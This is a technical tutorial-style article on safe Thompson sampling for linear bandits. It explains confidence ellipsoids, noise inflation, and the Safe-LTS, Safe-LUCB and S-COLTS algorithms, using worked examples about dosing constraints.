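# Safe Thompson sampling: credible sets, known safe actions and conservative baselines

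## Thompson sampling, credible sets and the kinds of safety constraint

Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling, is a method for making a series of choices while learning what each choice does. Before each choice, the learner draws one model of the world at random from its posterior, the probability distribution that combines its prior beliefs with the data so far. It takes the action that would be best if that model were true, observes the result and updates the posterior by Bayes' rule. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) traces the method to a 1933 proposal for dividing experimental effort between two treatments in clinical trials. Academic researchers largely ignored it for most of the next eighty years, but companies such as Google, Microsoft and Netflix have since adopted it.

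Thompson sampling does not by itself keep the learner away from harmful actions. When an action's effect is uncertain, a random draw will sometimes rank it highest, and trying it in a drug trial or on a power grid may hurt someone. Safe variants restrict which actions the learner can choose. Some allow only actions that pass a test against a cost limit. Others keep the learner near a baseline, an existing policy with acceptable performance, or limit the cost that a policy accumulates over time.

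### The bandit problem

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit. In each of T rounds, the learner picks one of several actions ("arms") and receives a random reward with an unknown average. It can exploit the arm with the highest average reward so far or explore one that might be better.

Russo and colleagues give an example with three arms, each of which gives a reward of 1 (a success) or 0 (a failure). The learner has tried the first two arms a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and the third arm five times, with 2 successes. If the learner started with a uniform prior, which treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, its posterior for each arm is a beta distribution whose two parameters are the number of successes plus one and the number of failures plus one. The third arm's posterior is Beta(3, 4), which has a mean of about 0.43 and a wide spread.

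A greedy learner would now play arm 1 more or less forever. Thompson sampling draws one success rate from each arm's posterior and plays the arm with the highest draw. If the draws are 0.61, 0.39 and 0.68, the learner plays arm 3. If arm 3 then fails, its posterior becomes Beta(3, 5), with a mean of 0.375, and the other two posteriors don't change. Over many draws from the original posteriors, arm 1 has the highest draw about 82% of the time, arm 3 about 18% and arm 2 almost never. These are also the posterior probabilities that each arm is the best one. The failure lowers arm 3's share to roughly 10%, whereas a success would raise it to about 29%.

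This is why the method explores efficiently, but it is also why it can do harm. If arm 3 were a dose of unknown toxicity, nearly one patient in five would receive it at this stage, and toxicity would play no part in the calculation. As a precaution, the tutorial suggests allowing only actions whose expected reward, on current beliefs, reaches some floor. This test is weak because, when the posterior is symmetric, an action that just meets the floor has an even chance of having a true expected reward below it.

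A learner is usually judged by its regret, the total expected reward it loses relative to always making the best choice. Under a safety constraint, regret is measured against the best safe action, so the learner isn't penalised for passing up an unsafe action with a higher expected reward. If regret over T rounds grows like √T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

### The linear bandit and the matrix V_t

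With thousands of possible actions the learner cannot try each one separately. The linear bandit gets round this by describing every action as a vector x of d numbers, its features, and assuming

r_t = x_t · θ* + noise,

where θ* is a fixed vector that the learner does not know. One trial now carries information about every action with similar features. Safety can enter in the same way. In the model of Moradipari, Amani and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information*, a second unknown vector μ* sets the expected cost x · μ*, the learner sees a noisy measurement of that cost after each action, and the expected cost must not exceed a known limit C.

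To estimate θ*, the learner uses ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty of λ times the squared length of the estimate:

θ̂_t = V_t⁻¹ Σ r_s x_s, with V_t = λI + Σ x_s x_sᵀ,

where both sums run over the rounds before t. The same formula with costs in place of rewards gives the estimate μ̂_t.

The matrix V_t is a record of where the learner has looked. It depends on the actions taken and not at all on the rewards. Take two features and λ = 1, and let the learner play the action (1, 0) a hundred times. V_t then has 101 and 1 on its diagonal. The uncertainty about any action x is proportional to its width,

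‖x‖_{V⁻¹} = √(xᵀ V_t⁻¹ x),

which has fallen to 0.10 for (1, 0) but is still 1 for (0, 1), exactly as before the first round. For the mixed action (0.6, 0.8) it is 0.80. Abeille and Lazaric (2016), in *Linear Thompson Sampling Revisited*, make the same point: playing one action over and over pins down θ* in that direction and leaves the others poorly estimated. Timid actions also teach slowly. A hundred steps of length 0.1 along (0, 1) add no more to V_t than a single step of length 1, which matters a good deal to a learner that must start with small, safe actions.

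The same matrix defines a distance between parameters, ‖θ − θ̂_t‖_V = √((θ − θ̂_t)ᵀ V_t (θ − θ̂_t)), in which errors along well-explored directions count heavily. The two norms fit together through the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

|x · (θ − θ̂_t)| ≤ ‖x‖_{V⁻¹} · ‖θ − θ̂_t‖_V.

A bound on the distance between θ̂_t and θ* therefore also bounds the prediction error for every action at once. The widths of the chosen actions also cannot stay large. If no action is longer than 1 and λ is at least 1, the squared widths add up to at most 2d log(1 + T/λ) over T rounds, however the learner picks the actions. The √T in most regret bounds comes from this limit on the sum.

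### Credible and confidence ellipsoids

Suppose the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², and the prior for θ* is Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ²/λ in every direction. The posterior is then Gaussian with mean θ̂_t and covariance σ²V_t⁻¹. A 95% credible set contains 95% of the posterior probability. The natural choice is an ellipsoid centred at θ̂_t, which is longer in directions that have been explored less. For d = 10 and σ = 1, its radius in the V-norm is 4.28.

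A confidence set has to meet a different standard. It must contain the true θ* with probability at least 1 − δ over the possible data, whatever θ* is within an assumed bound. Moradipari and colleagues use an ellipsoid with the same centre and shape but the radius

β_t = R √(d log((1 + (t − 1)L²/λ)/δ)) + √λ S,

where R bounds the scale of the noise, L the length of any action and S the length of θ*. With d = 10, t = 1000, δ = 0.05 and the other constants at 1, β_t is about 10.9. That is more than two and a half times the radius of the credible set.

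Part of the extra width removes the dependence on the prior. A credible set's 95% coverage is an average over parameters drawn from the prior, so the real coverage can be far lower if the prior is wrong. The last term, √λ S, accounts for the ridge penalty pulling the estimate towards zero, which matters when θ* is large. The formula also holds for any noise with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. The most important benefit for safety is coverage over time. *Improved Algorithms for Stochastic Linear Bandits Using Tail Bounds for Martingale Mixtures* (Flynn, Reeb and colleagues, 2023) defines a confidence sequence as a series of sets that, with probability 1 − δ, contain the true parameter in all rounds simultaneously. A learner that computes a new 95% credible set in each of a thousand rounds should expect about fifty of them to miss the true parameter, even with a perfect prior.

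A Bayesian model can still supply a confidence set, though not by cutting off the outer 5% of the posterior. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) describes one such set, which contains every parameter whose posterior density has not fallen too far relative to its prior density. The set's posterior probability is typically not 1 − δ.

### Why the proofs add noise

The distinction between the two kinds of set has a counterpart in regret. Bayesian regret averages regret over values of θ* drawn from the prior, and plain Thompson sampling does well by this measure. Given the data, the true θ* and the sampled θ̃_t have the same distribution, so on average the best value in the sampled model equals the best value in the real one. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) bounds the Bayesian regret of Thompson sampling for a wide range of problems. In the linear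 case, the bound is of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors.

Frequentist regret is defined for one fixed θ*, so the symmetry no longer holds. The standard proofs use optimism instead. They show that, with constant probability in each round, the highest value in the sampled model is at least the true value of the best action. An ordinary posterior draw may not satisfy this condition in high dimensions. *On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling* (Hamidi and Bayati, 2020) gives a geometric explanation. The error in θ̂_t has a V-norm of about √d, and in a bad case it lies entirely along the best action, so the learner underestimates that action's value by about √d widths. The random perturbation is just as long but spreads over d directions, so it contributes only about one width along that action. To compensate, the proofs enlarge the noise by a factor of about √d.

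Abeille and Lazaric write the resulting algorithm as

θ̃_t = θ̂_t + β_t V_t^(−1/2) η_t,

where η_t is random noise whose component in any given direction exceeds 1 with some fixed probability. For standard Gaussian noise that probability is 0.16. The multiplier β_t, which itself grows like √d, supplies the inflation. After this change θ̃_t is no longer a draw from the posterior, and the price is a regret bound of order d^(3/2)√T instead of d√T.

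In general, the inflation cannot be dropped. Hamidi and Bayati construct problems in which the regret of uninflated linear Thompson sampling grows in proportion to the number of rounds, for a time that grows exponentially with d. In these problems, the learner chooses between a good action that it underrates and the action 0, which gives no reward and no information. Because the learner learns nothing from picking 0, it picks 0 again. This happens when the assumed prior or noise does not match the real one, even if the real noise is smaller than assumed.

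Abeille, Janz and Pike-Burke (2025), in *When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)*, prove a regret bound of order d√T log T without inflation when the action set is smooth and strongly convex, as a ball is. This is little help under a safety constraint, because a linear limit that cuts through a ball leaves a flat face and a sharp edge, and the theorem no longer applies. Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling*, interpret the inflated algorithm as Bayesian updating that counts each observation as only about 1/d of an observation, which multiplies the posterior variance by d. They also prove a lower bound of order d^(3/2)√T at that setting, so the extra √d comes from the inflation itself and not from a loose proof.

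### Why one sample cannot certify an action

Thompson sampling draws one reward model from the posterior. If it also draws one cost model and allows every action that is safe in that model, it can allow actions that are probably unsafe. Suppose the posterior for an action's expected cost is Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s. A single draw falls below the limit C with probability Φ((C − m)/s), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The action is therefore allowed in half of all draws when m = C, and in 16% of draws when m is one standard deviation above C.

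Testing many actions makes this worse. If ten actions have posteriors centred on the limit and independent draws, the chance that at least one passes is 99.9%, and the learner then picks the most rewarding of those that passed. Enlarging the noise also makes it worse. With d = 10 and noise enlarged by √10, the action one standard deviation over the limit passes 38% of the time. The noise that makes the learner explore rewards also makes the draw an unreliable test of safety. *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025), which does sample the constraints, points out that the action chosen this way need not be safe, and that sometimes no action satisfies the sampled constraints at all. For bandits with separate arms, there is a proof that single-sample rules fail.

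A confidence set gives a proper test. Moradipari and colleagues admit an action only if it meets the limit for every cost vector in the confidence ellipsoid, which comes down to

x · μ̂_t + β_t ‖x‖_{V⁻¹} ≤ C.

The actions that pass form the estimated safe set. As long as the ellipsoid contains μ*, they all satisfy the constraint, but many other safe actions fail the test until the learner has explored in their direction. Researchers call this deliberate strictness "pessimism".

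### Three kinds of constraint

"Safe" can mean several things in this literature. The strictest common version limits the expected cost in every round: x_t · μ* ≤ C for all t. Gangrade and Saligrama measure violations by adding up the excess max(0, x_t · μ* − C) over the rounds, so rounds below the limit cannot offset rounds above it. Hard enforcement requires this total to be zero throughout, with high probability, and is possible only if the learner knows some safe action in advance. Soft enforcement lets the total grow, but more slowly than the number of rounds. It therefore permits violations, and most of them may affect the people in the earliest rounds.

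A second version compares cumulative reward with a baseline. The learner's total expected reward must at all times stay above, say, 90% of what the baseline would have earned, so earlier good rounds can make up for later bad ones. If the baseline earns 0.5 per round and the learner matches it for 1000 rounds, the learner can then earn nothing for the next 111 rounds without breaking the constraint. That may be acceptable for a company's advertising revenue, but for patients it means that good results for some offset bad results for others. Only the range of the rewards limits how bad a single round can be.

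The third version limits expected cost over an episode or over the long run, and it belongs to problems in which actions have lasting effects. A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving to each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. Bandits are the special case with one state. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost function and a limit. In the most popular form, as Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, the task is to

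maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ C,

where V_r(π) and V_c(π) are the expected total reward and expected total cost of policy π over an episode. (Some problems have no episodes and use the long-run average cost per step.) Thompson sampling carries over directly: the learner draws one complete set of transition probabilities, computes the best policy for it and follows that policy for a while.

An episode limit allows a high-cost step if the costs of the other steps are low enough. Because the limit applies to expected cost, it also allows an occasional episode with a very high cost. For example, a policy with a cost of 0 in 99 episodes out of 100 and 100 in the other satisfies a limit of 1. A limit on the long-run average is even looser, because any finite amount of early cost has no effect on that average. A learner that incurs a cost of 1 in each of its first thousand steps and 0.05 in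 every later step therefore meets an average limit of 0.1.

How much protection a limit on the expected total cost gives depends on how the cost is defined and where the limit is set. If the cost is 1 for each visit to an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, the expected total is at least as large as the probability of ever entering such a state. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to relate the two kinds of constraint. A limit of 0.01 therefore keeps the chance of any visit at or below 1%, but a limit of 5 guarantees almost nothing about whether the learner enters an unsafe state.

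### Expected cost and realised cost

Even the strict per-round constraint applies to an action's expected cost, x_t · μ*, rather than the cost that actually occurs. The same is true of most guarantees for safe bandits. If the noise is symmetric and an action's expected cost equals the limit, its actual cost will exceed the limit about half the time, even though the algorithm satisfies the constraint.

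Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, a paper from August 2026, tackle the realised cost directly. They have in mind dosing problems, where a larger dose raises both the average side effect and its variability. In their model the learner sees a patient's features X_t and picks a dose a between 0 and 1, and a known increasing function g(a) multiplies the cost together with its noise. They require the realised cost to stay at or below C with probability at least 1 − δ in each round. It is enough that

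g(a) · (X_t · μ* + κ √(2 log(1/δ))) ≤ C,

where κ bounds the scale of the noise. The second term in the bracket is the allowance for bad luck, and it can be large. Take a limit of 1, an average cost of 0.5 at full dose, κ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01. A constraint on expected cost allows the full dose. The constraint on realised cost allows only g(a) ≤ 0.496, or about half the effect.

In their experiments, the realised cost exceeded the limit in 0.02% of rounds. With a method that constrains only the expected cost, it did so in 13% to 24% of rounds, depending on the limit. The comparison is a little unfair, as they acknowledge, because the other method was not designed to limit the realised cost. It does show how often the realised cost can exceed the limit under an expected-cost guarantee when the noise is large.

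The new guarantee applies to each round separately, so with δ = 0.01 it would allow about a hundred violations over 10,000 rounds. It also requires the dose-response function g and a valid bound on the noise. The regret bound, of order d√T, compares the learner with the best policy under the same strict constraint, so it doesn't count the reward lost by using the smaller doses. The algorithm chooses actions using the highest plausible reward and the highest plausible cost, so it is not a form of Thompson sampling. Dragazis and Pacchiano leave Bayesian approaches to the problem for future work.

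## Safe linear Thompson sampling: sample the reward, bound the constraint

Safe Linear Thompson Sampling (Safe-LTS) uses a random draw to estimate rewards and a confidence set to check which actions are safe. Moradipari and colleagues published it as a preprint in 2019 and in a journal in 2021. As far as they knew, it was the first Thompson sampling algorithm for linear bandits with a proven regret bound under a safety constraint that applies in every round.

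The action in each round must satisfy x_t · μ* ≤ C, and after each action the learner sees the reward r_t and a noisy measurement w_t of x_t · μ*. In a clinical trial, x_t would describe the treatment, μ* how strongly patients react to it, and C the worst average reaction that the doctors will accept.

### The algorithm

The learner first chooses an overall failure probability δ and sets δ′ = δ/(6T), which goes into the formula for the radius β_t. Each round then has seven steps:

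1. Draw a random noise vector η_t.
2. Update V_t and compute the ridge estimates θ̂_t and μ̂_t.
3. Form the sampled reward vector θ̃_t = θ̂_t + β_t V_t^(−1/2) η_t.
4. Build the confidence ellipsoid for the costs: every vector v with ‖v − μ̂_t‖_V ≤ β_t.
5. Keep only the actions with x · v ≤ C for every v in the ellipsoid. This is the estimated safe set.
6. Play the action in that set with the highest sampled reward, x · θ̃_t.
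7. Observe r_t and w_t.

Step 5 reduces to checking whether x · μ̂_t + β_t ‖x‖_{V⁻¹} ≤ C for each action x, because the worst cost vector for x in the ellipsoid is μ̂_t + β_t V_t⁻¹x / ‖x‖_{V⁻¹}.

The learner uses the random draw only to choose among the admitted actions. Safety therefore depends only on whether the ellipsoid contains μ*, no matter how large the noise in step 1 is or how inaccurate the sampled rewards are.

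Step 6 always picks an action at the edge of what the learner can prove safe or at the edge of the action set, because a linear function reaches its maximum over a convex set on the boundary. In the first round θ̂_1 is zero and θ̃_1 is pure noise, so the learner takes the largest provably safe step in a random direction.

### How the safe set grows

Take two features, a disc of radius 1 as the action set, S = L = λ = 1, R = 0.1, C = 0.5 and δ′ = 0.001. In the first round

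β_1 = 0.1 √(2 log 1000) + 1 ≈ 1.37.

There is no data yet, so μ̂_1 = 0 and V_1 is the identity matrix. The test becomes 1.37 ‖x‖ ≤ 0.5, and the estimated safe set is a disc of radius 0.36. This is stricter than necessary if the learner already knows that μ* has norm at most 1, because every action with norm below 0.5 is then safe.

Now let μ* = (0.6, 0), and suppose the learner plays (0.36, 0) a hundred times and the noise happens to be zero each time. V_t then has 13.96 and 1 on its diagonal. The estimate of the first cost coefficient is 0.557, a little below 0.6 because of the ridge penalty, and β_t has risen to 1.48. For an action (x, 0) the test is

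0.557x + 1.48x/√13.96 = 0.953x ≤ 0.5,

so the limit on that axis is now 0.52. The true limit is 0.5/0.6 = 0.83. A hundred more plays at 0.52 would raise it to 0.61, and another hundred at 0.61 to 0.66. If the learner stayed at the edge for 10,000 rounds, it would get to about 0.81.

Along (0, 1), where the learner has no data, the set's limit has fallen from 0.36 to 0.34 because β_t has grown. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, point out that a learner can prevent this kind of shrinkage by intersecting each new ellipsoid with all the earlier ones. Along (−1, 0), the set now reaches the edge of the disc. The learner has never tried an action there, but it infers from the linear model that if a step to the right raises the cost, a step to the left must lower it.

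A tighter limit slows growth disproportionately, because each play adds to V_t in proportion to the square of its length. With C = 0.1 the initial radius is 0.073, so a hundred plays at the edge add only 0.53 to the first diagonal entry, compared with 13 under the looser limit. After those plays the radius along the axis is 0.071, slightly smaller than at the start, because the growth of β_t has outweighed the new data. After a thousand plays it is about 0.09, still well below the true limit of 0.17.

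### When the best action is out of reach

Safety is easy to prove in this analysis, but it is hard to show that the learner doesn't get stuck choosing small, safe actions with low reward.

The constraint invalidates the first step of the usual optimism argument. Without a constraint, the learner maximises over a set that contains the best action x*, so its choice has a sampled value of at least x* · θ̃_t. Optimism then only requires the sampled value of x* to exceed its true value. When the learner must choose from an estimated safe set, x* may lie outside that set, so the chosen action may have a sampled value below x* · θ̃_t.

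In the example, let θ* = (1, 0). The best safe action is (0.83, 0), with a reward of 0.83, but in the first round the learner cannot go beyond 0.36. An admitted action can have a sampled value of 0.83 only if the sampled vector has length at least 2.29, more than twice the length of θ*.

Moradipari and colleagues get round this by comparing the learner's choice with a shrunken copy of the best action, α_t x*, which points the same way but is short enough to pass the test. The estimate μ̂_t can be off by β_t in the V-norm, and the ellipsoid extends β_t beyond the estimate. So α_t x* certainly passes if

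α_t (x* · μ* + 2β_t ‖x*‖_{V⁻¹}) ≤ C.

Since x* is safe, x* · μ* is at most C, and it suffices to choose

1/α_t = 1 + (2/C) β_t ‖x*‖_{V⁻¹}.

The learner picks the best admitted action under θ̃_t, and α_t x* is one of the candidates. Its choice therefore has a sampled value of at least α_t x* · θ̃_t. The draw is optimistic if this is at least x* · θ*, or equivalently if

x* · θ̃_t ≥ x* · θ* + (2/C) β_t ‖x*‖_{V⁻¹} (x* · θ*).

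The last term is the price of shrinking. To pay it, the noise has to push up the sampled value of x*. That push equals β_t ‖x*‖_{V⁻¹} times u · η_t, the component of the noise along a certain unit vector u. It also has to make up for the error in θ̂_t, which can lower the estimated value of x* by as much as β_t ‖x*‖_{V⁻¹}. The true reward x* · θ* is at most LS. Every term now contains the factor β_t ‖x*‖_{V⁻¹}, and dividing by it leaves

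u · η_t ≥ 1 + 2LS/C.

Without a constraint the right-hand side would be 1, so the algorithm enlarges its noise by the factor 1 + 2LS/C. If the noise is Gaussian with this standard deviation in each coordinate, the condition holds with probability 0.16 in every round, the same as for ordinary linear Thompson sampling. For L = S = 1 the factor is 5 when C = 0.5 and 21 when C = 0.1. This factor is in addition to the √d inflation that the unconstrained proofs already require through β_t.

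The proof relies on this cancellation. When the learner knows little about x*, it may have to shrink x* a lot, but the same uncertainty makes the random push large. Both decrease as data accumulate. The proof therefore doesn't need to show that the learner has explored every direction, which is hard to prove for an algorithm that chooses its own data.

The factor is a worst-case value, though, and is often larger than necessary. In the first round of the example, the proof shrinks the best action to 18% of its length, while the actual test would allow 44%. A noise component of 1.67 would be enough for optimism, but the proof uses 5. The factor also stays above 1 when no action can break the limit, as at C = LS, where the formula gives 3.

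### The safe action in the assumptions

The assumptions of Safe-LTS guarantee a safe action, though the algorithm doesn't take one as an input. The action set must include the origin and C must be positive, so the action 0 has an expected cost of 0 · μ* = 0, which is below C whatever μ* is. The "side information" in the paper's title means the cost measurements, not a known safe action.

The learner thus knows one safe action, 0, and its exact safety margin, Γ = C. Action 0 keeps the estimated safe set from being empty, and the proof shrinks x* towards it. Action 0 also explains the term 2LS/C in the factor 1 + 2LS/C. It has zero reward, so its reward gap Δ equals the best action's reward, which is at most LS. The factor is therefore at least 1 + 2Δ/Γ. Gangrade and Saligrama, who compare regret bounds across safe linear bandits, list Safe-LTS with a factor of 1 + Δ/Γ, which differs only in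 the constant.

In medicine, Moradipari and colleagues assume that the doctor knows at the outset a set of harmless but possibly ineffective treatments, which is plausible for many drugs. The mathematical assumption is stronger. The cost model has no constant term, so a patient who receives nothing must have an expected cost of exactly zero on the chosen scale, and any background risk has to be subtracted first.

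Shrinking x* also requires that every scaled-down version of an available action be available. This holds for drug doses, which a doctor can halve, but not for the choice of whether to operate.

### The regret bound

With probability at least 1 − δ, every action is safe and the regret satisfies

R(T) ≤ [β_T + γ_T (1 + 4/p)] √(2dT log(1 + TL²/λ)) + (4γ_T/p) √((8TL²/λ) log(4/δ)).

Here p is the probability that the noise is large enough in a given direction, 0.16 for the Gaussian above. The quantity γ_T bounds how far the sampled vector strays from the estimate:

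γ_T = β_T (1 + 2LS/C) √(c d log(c′d/δ′)),

where c and c′ are constants that depend on the noise distribution. (Both equal 2 for a Gaussian.)

The proof splits each round's regret into two gaps. The first, between the sampled and true values of the action played, is at most (β_t + γ_t) times that action's width. The second, between the true value of x* and the sampled value of the action played, is at most zero in optimistic rounds. In other rounds it is at most 2γ_t times the average width of the actions that optimistic draws would select. At least a fraction p/2 of all draws are optimistic, so this average is at most 2/p times the average over all draws, which gives the 4γ_T/p in the regret bound. The widths of the chosen actions sum to at most √(2dT log(1 + TL²/λ)), as in any linear bandit.

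Ignoring logarithms, the regret bound is of order d^(3/2)√T, the same as for linear Thompson sampling without a constraint. Moradipari and colleagues call this "perhaps surprising", and it is an achievement that the constraint doesn't change how the bound grows with time. But the order leaves out the factor 1 + 2LS/C, which makes the bound for C = 0.1 about four times the bound for C = 0.5.

The regret bound is also too loose to predict the actual regret. With the constants of the worked example, Gaussian noise, δ = 0.05 and T = 10,000, it is about two million. Regret per round is at most 2LS = 2, so the total cannot exceed 20,000 even if the learner always chooses the worst action. The bound falls below the trivial limit of 2T only after hundreds of millions of rounds. The theorem's safety guarantee, however, applies from the first round.

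### Safe-LUCB and its exploration phase

The main earlier algorithm for this kind of problem is Safe-LUCB, which Amani and colleagues proposed a few months before Safe-LTS. It uses upper confidence bounds (UCB) instead of Thompson sampling. The learner evaluates each action under the most favourable parameter in the confidence set, then plays the action with the highest value. As in Safe-LTS, the learner chooses only from an estimated safe set.

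In this slightly different setting, the constraint has the form μᵀBx ≤ c, where B is a known matrix and μ is the same unknown vector that determines the losses (the negative rewards). The learner gets no separate cost measurements, so it learns about safety only from the losses.

Safe-LUCB begins with T′ rounds of pure exploration, in which the learner ignores rewards and picks actions at random from those with ‖Bx‖ ≤ c/S, a small set guaranteed to be safe. Amani and colleagues show that, because these actions are random and spread over all directions, every eigenvalue of V_t grows in proportion to T′. After this phase, the width of any action is at most of order 1/√T′, so the estimated safe set is close to the true one in every direction.

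How long the phase must last depends on the safety margin of the best action, which Amani and colleagues call the safety gap. If the margin is positive and the learner knows its size, or at least a positive lower bound on it, a number of exploration rounds that grows only logarithmically with T will bring x* into the estimated safe set for good. The regret is then of order √T. If the margin is zero or unknown, x* may stay just outside, and each later round loses an amount of order 1/√T′. The total is roughly

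T′ + T/√T′,

which is smallest when T′ is of order T^(2/3). That gives regret of order T^(2/3), again up to logarithms. For T = 10,000, √T is 100 and T^(2/3) is 464.

The T^(2/3) case is the important one. Rewards are linear and the action set is convex, so if the best safe action satisfies the constraint with any margin, it is also the best action overall. If a better unsafe action existed, the learner could move slightly towards it, gain reward and still be safe. So on a convex set the √T bound covers only problems where the constraint excludes no better action. This argument fails for a finite list of arms, because the best safe arm can easily have some margin even when a better unsafe arm exists. Amani and colleagues used such lists to test a variant that estimates the margin during exploration and stops exploring early. It did much better than the worst-case schedule, but they give no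 separate regret analysis for it.

They also tested skipping the exploration phase. In one two-dimensional problem, 1,054 exploration rounds were enough to bring the best action into the estimated safe set. Without them, the best action was still outside after 50,000 rounds, because the learner, relying on optimism alone, kept choosing actions that gave it little information about the missing part of the safe set.

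Safe-LTS has no such phase. The proof for Safe-LUCB requires the loss from shrinking x* to be small in every round, which takes data in all directions. The proof for Safe-LTS requires only that this loss be no larger than the random push. Moradipari and colleagues note that their argument also works without cost measurements when B is the identity, where it improves the regret bound from T^(2/3) to √T. This is a narrow case, in which reward and cost are the same quantity and the limit is a cap on it. They have no such result for other matrices B.

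### The experiments

All the experiments with Safe-LTS use simulated data that fit the linear model exactly. The standard set-up has 10,000 rounds and a noise scale of R = 0.1. The reward and cost vectors come from a standard normal distribution, and the limit C is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The preprint describes the actions as points in a four-dimensional cube, but the journal version gives two dimensions for what seem to be the same experiments.

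The first experiment compared Safe-LTS with ordinary linear Thompson sampling that was given the true safe set. Averaged over 20 random problems, Safe-LTS had higher regret, but its regret grew at a similar rate. A third version, which started with the enlarged noise and steadily reduced all of it to zero over the run, did better than standard Safe-LTS. The reasoning is that the learner needs the large noise mainly at the start, when the estimated safe set is small. This version has no regret bound, but it is as safe as the original because the noise does not affect which actions are admissible.

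Safe-LTS had lower average regret than Safe-LUCB over 30 random problems, and its results varied much less from one problem to the next. However, the comparison puts Safe-LUCB at a disadvantage. Exact UCB optimisation is hard, so the researchers replaced the ellipsoid in Safe-LUCB with a larger, flat-sided set, which makes the method more cautious than its theory requires.

They also built two simpler UCB methods with no exploration phase. The "naive" method picks the most optimistic action in the estimated safe set. The "inflated" method does the same after multiplying the radius of the reward ellipsoid by 1 + 2LS/C, the factor from the Safe-LTS proof. Safe-LTS beat the naive method throughout, but the inflated method had lower regret than Safe-LTS on randomly generated problems.

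The evidence on the other side comes from a single problem, with θ* = (0.5766, −0.1899), μ* = (0.2138, −0.0020) and C = 0.0615. On this problem, the regret of the inflated method grew almost linearly, while Safe-LTS did well. The second feature barely affects the constraint, so the true safe set is very long in that direction, and the best action in the square [−1, 1]² is about (0.28, −1). The learner can discover this only by testing the second feature, starting with very small steps. Moradipari and colleagues conclude that the randomness of Thompson sampling is crucial for expanding the safe set.

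Another experiment set the limit C to 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Regret rose as C fell, in line with the bound. A lower limit shrinks the safe set, but it also makes the algorithm add more noise. In this problem the noise factor rises from 5 at C = 1 to 6.7 at C = 0.7. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects, so it isn't clear how much of the added regret was unavoidable. None of the experiments measured how often a cost exceeded the limit.

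### Does the safe set need randomness to grow?

Later theory casts doubt on the claim that randomness is crucial. Moradipari and colleagues knew of no way to extend their proof to the inflated UCB method. Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, then proved a bound for a nearly identical method. They multiply the radius of the reward ellipsoid by 1 + 2/(τ − c₀), where τ is the cost limit and c₀ is the cost of a known safe action. This factor is the same as in the inflated UCB method when the safe action has cost 0 and rewards are at most 1. The regret bound is of order d√T/(τ − c₀), and the method uses no exploration phase or random draw of the reward vector.

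Their constraint is looser because only the average cost must stay below the limit, so the learner could randomise between a safe action and an unsafe one. But Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023) explain in *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* that the method can be adapted to a limit on every action, with the same d√T rate.

The almost linear curve in the awkward problem doesn't contradict these theorems. For C = 0.0615 and 10,000 rounds, the bound of Pacchiano and colleagues is above 20,000, while a learner that always played the action 0 would incur regret of only about 3,500. A √T bound with such a large constant allows a long initial stretch of nearly linear regret. So a deterministic rule can expand the safe set too, and the experiment shows at most that it can be slow.

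Hutchinson and colleagues also question the fixed inflation factor, which Safe-LTS shares with these UCB methods. Their algorithm, ROFUL, first picks a direction using an optimistic safe set, which contains every action that might be safe. It then goes as far in that direction as the pessimistic test permits. Separating these two steps makes the inflation factor unnecessary, and ROFUL does better than the inflated methods when the constraint is not very restrictive. ROFUL also always permits actions that the known bound on the cost vector is enough to prove safe, so it would start the worked example with a radius of 0.5, whereas Safe-LTS starts with 0.36.

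The best UCB methods have a regret bound smaller than that of Safe-LTS by a factor of √d, but this advantage is hard to realise in practice. A UCB method must maximise x · θ̂_t + β_t ‖x‖_{V⁻¹}, which curves upwards and can have many local maxima. Gangrade and Saligrama list the exact versions as NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all cases in a reasonable time. The usual workaround replaces the ellipsoid with a larger, flat-sided set that has 2d corners and solves one easier problem for each corner. Using the larger set multiplies the regret bound by √d, which makes it d^(3/2)√T, the same as for Safe-LTS.

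Safe-LTS reaches the same rate by solving a single convex problem per round, because the objective is linear once the learner has drawn θ̃_t. The curved safety constraint is still computationally demanding, and Gangrade and Saligrama's S-COLTS algorithm is faster because it replaces that constraint with a sampled linear one.

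## Sampling the constraints too and scaling back to a known safe action

S-COLTS (Scaling Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling), which Gangrade and Saligrama presented at NeurIPS 2025, samples the constraints as well as the reward. Since a single sample cannot certify that an action is safe, the learner treats the best action in the sampled model only as a proposal. It then moves from the proposal towards a known safe action, only as far as needed for the confidence sets to certify the result.

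The scaling step comes from the ROFUL algorithm of Hutchinson and colleagues, which is very slow to compute. ROFUL first chooses a direction optimistically. With d features and m constraints, the usual relaxation of this step requires solving (2d)^(m+1) optimisation problems in every round, or about 3.6 trillion for nine features and nine constraints. S-COLTS instead makes one random draw and solves one optimisation problem per round.

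### How the learner picks an action

The learner must now respect m limits at once, x · μ*_i ≤ C_i for i = 1, …, m. After each action x, it sees noisy measurements of the reward and of each x · μ*_i. These measurements all come from the same actions, so one matrix V_t describes the uncertainty in every estimate. An action's safety margin Γ is the smallest of the m differences C_i − x · μ*_i. The learner starts with a known safe action, x_safe, whose margin is positive but may be unknown.

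Leaving aside an opening phase in which the learner studies x_safe, each round has five steps:

1. Draw a random vector ζ of length √(3d), with every direction equally likely.
2. Form the sampled reward vector θ̃_t = θ̂_t + β_t V_t^(−1/2) ζ and, for every constraint, the sampled cost vector μ̃_i = μ̂_i − β_t V_t^(−1/2) ζ.
3. Find the preliminary action b_t, which has the highest sampled reward among the actions that satisfy all the sampled constraints.
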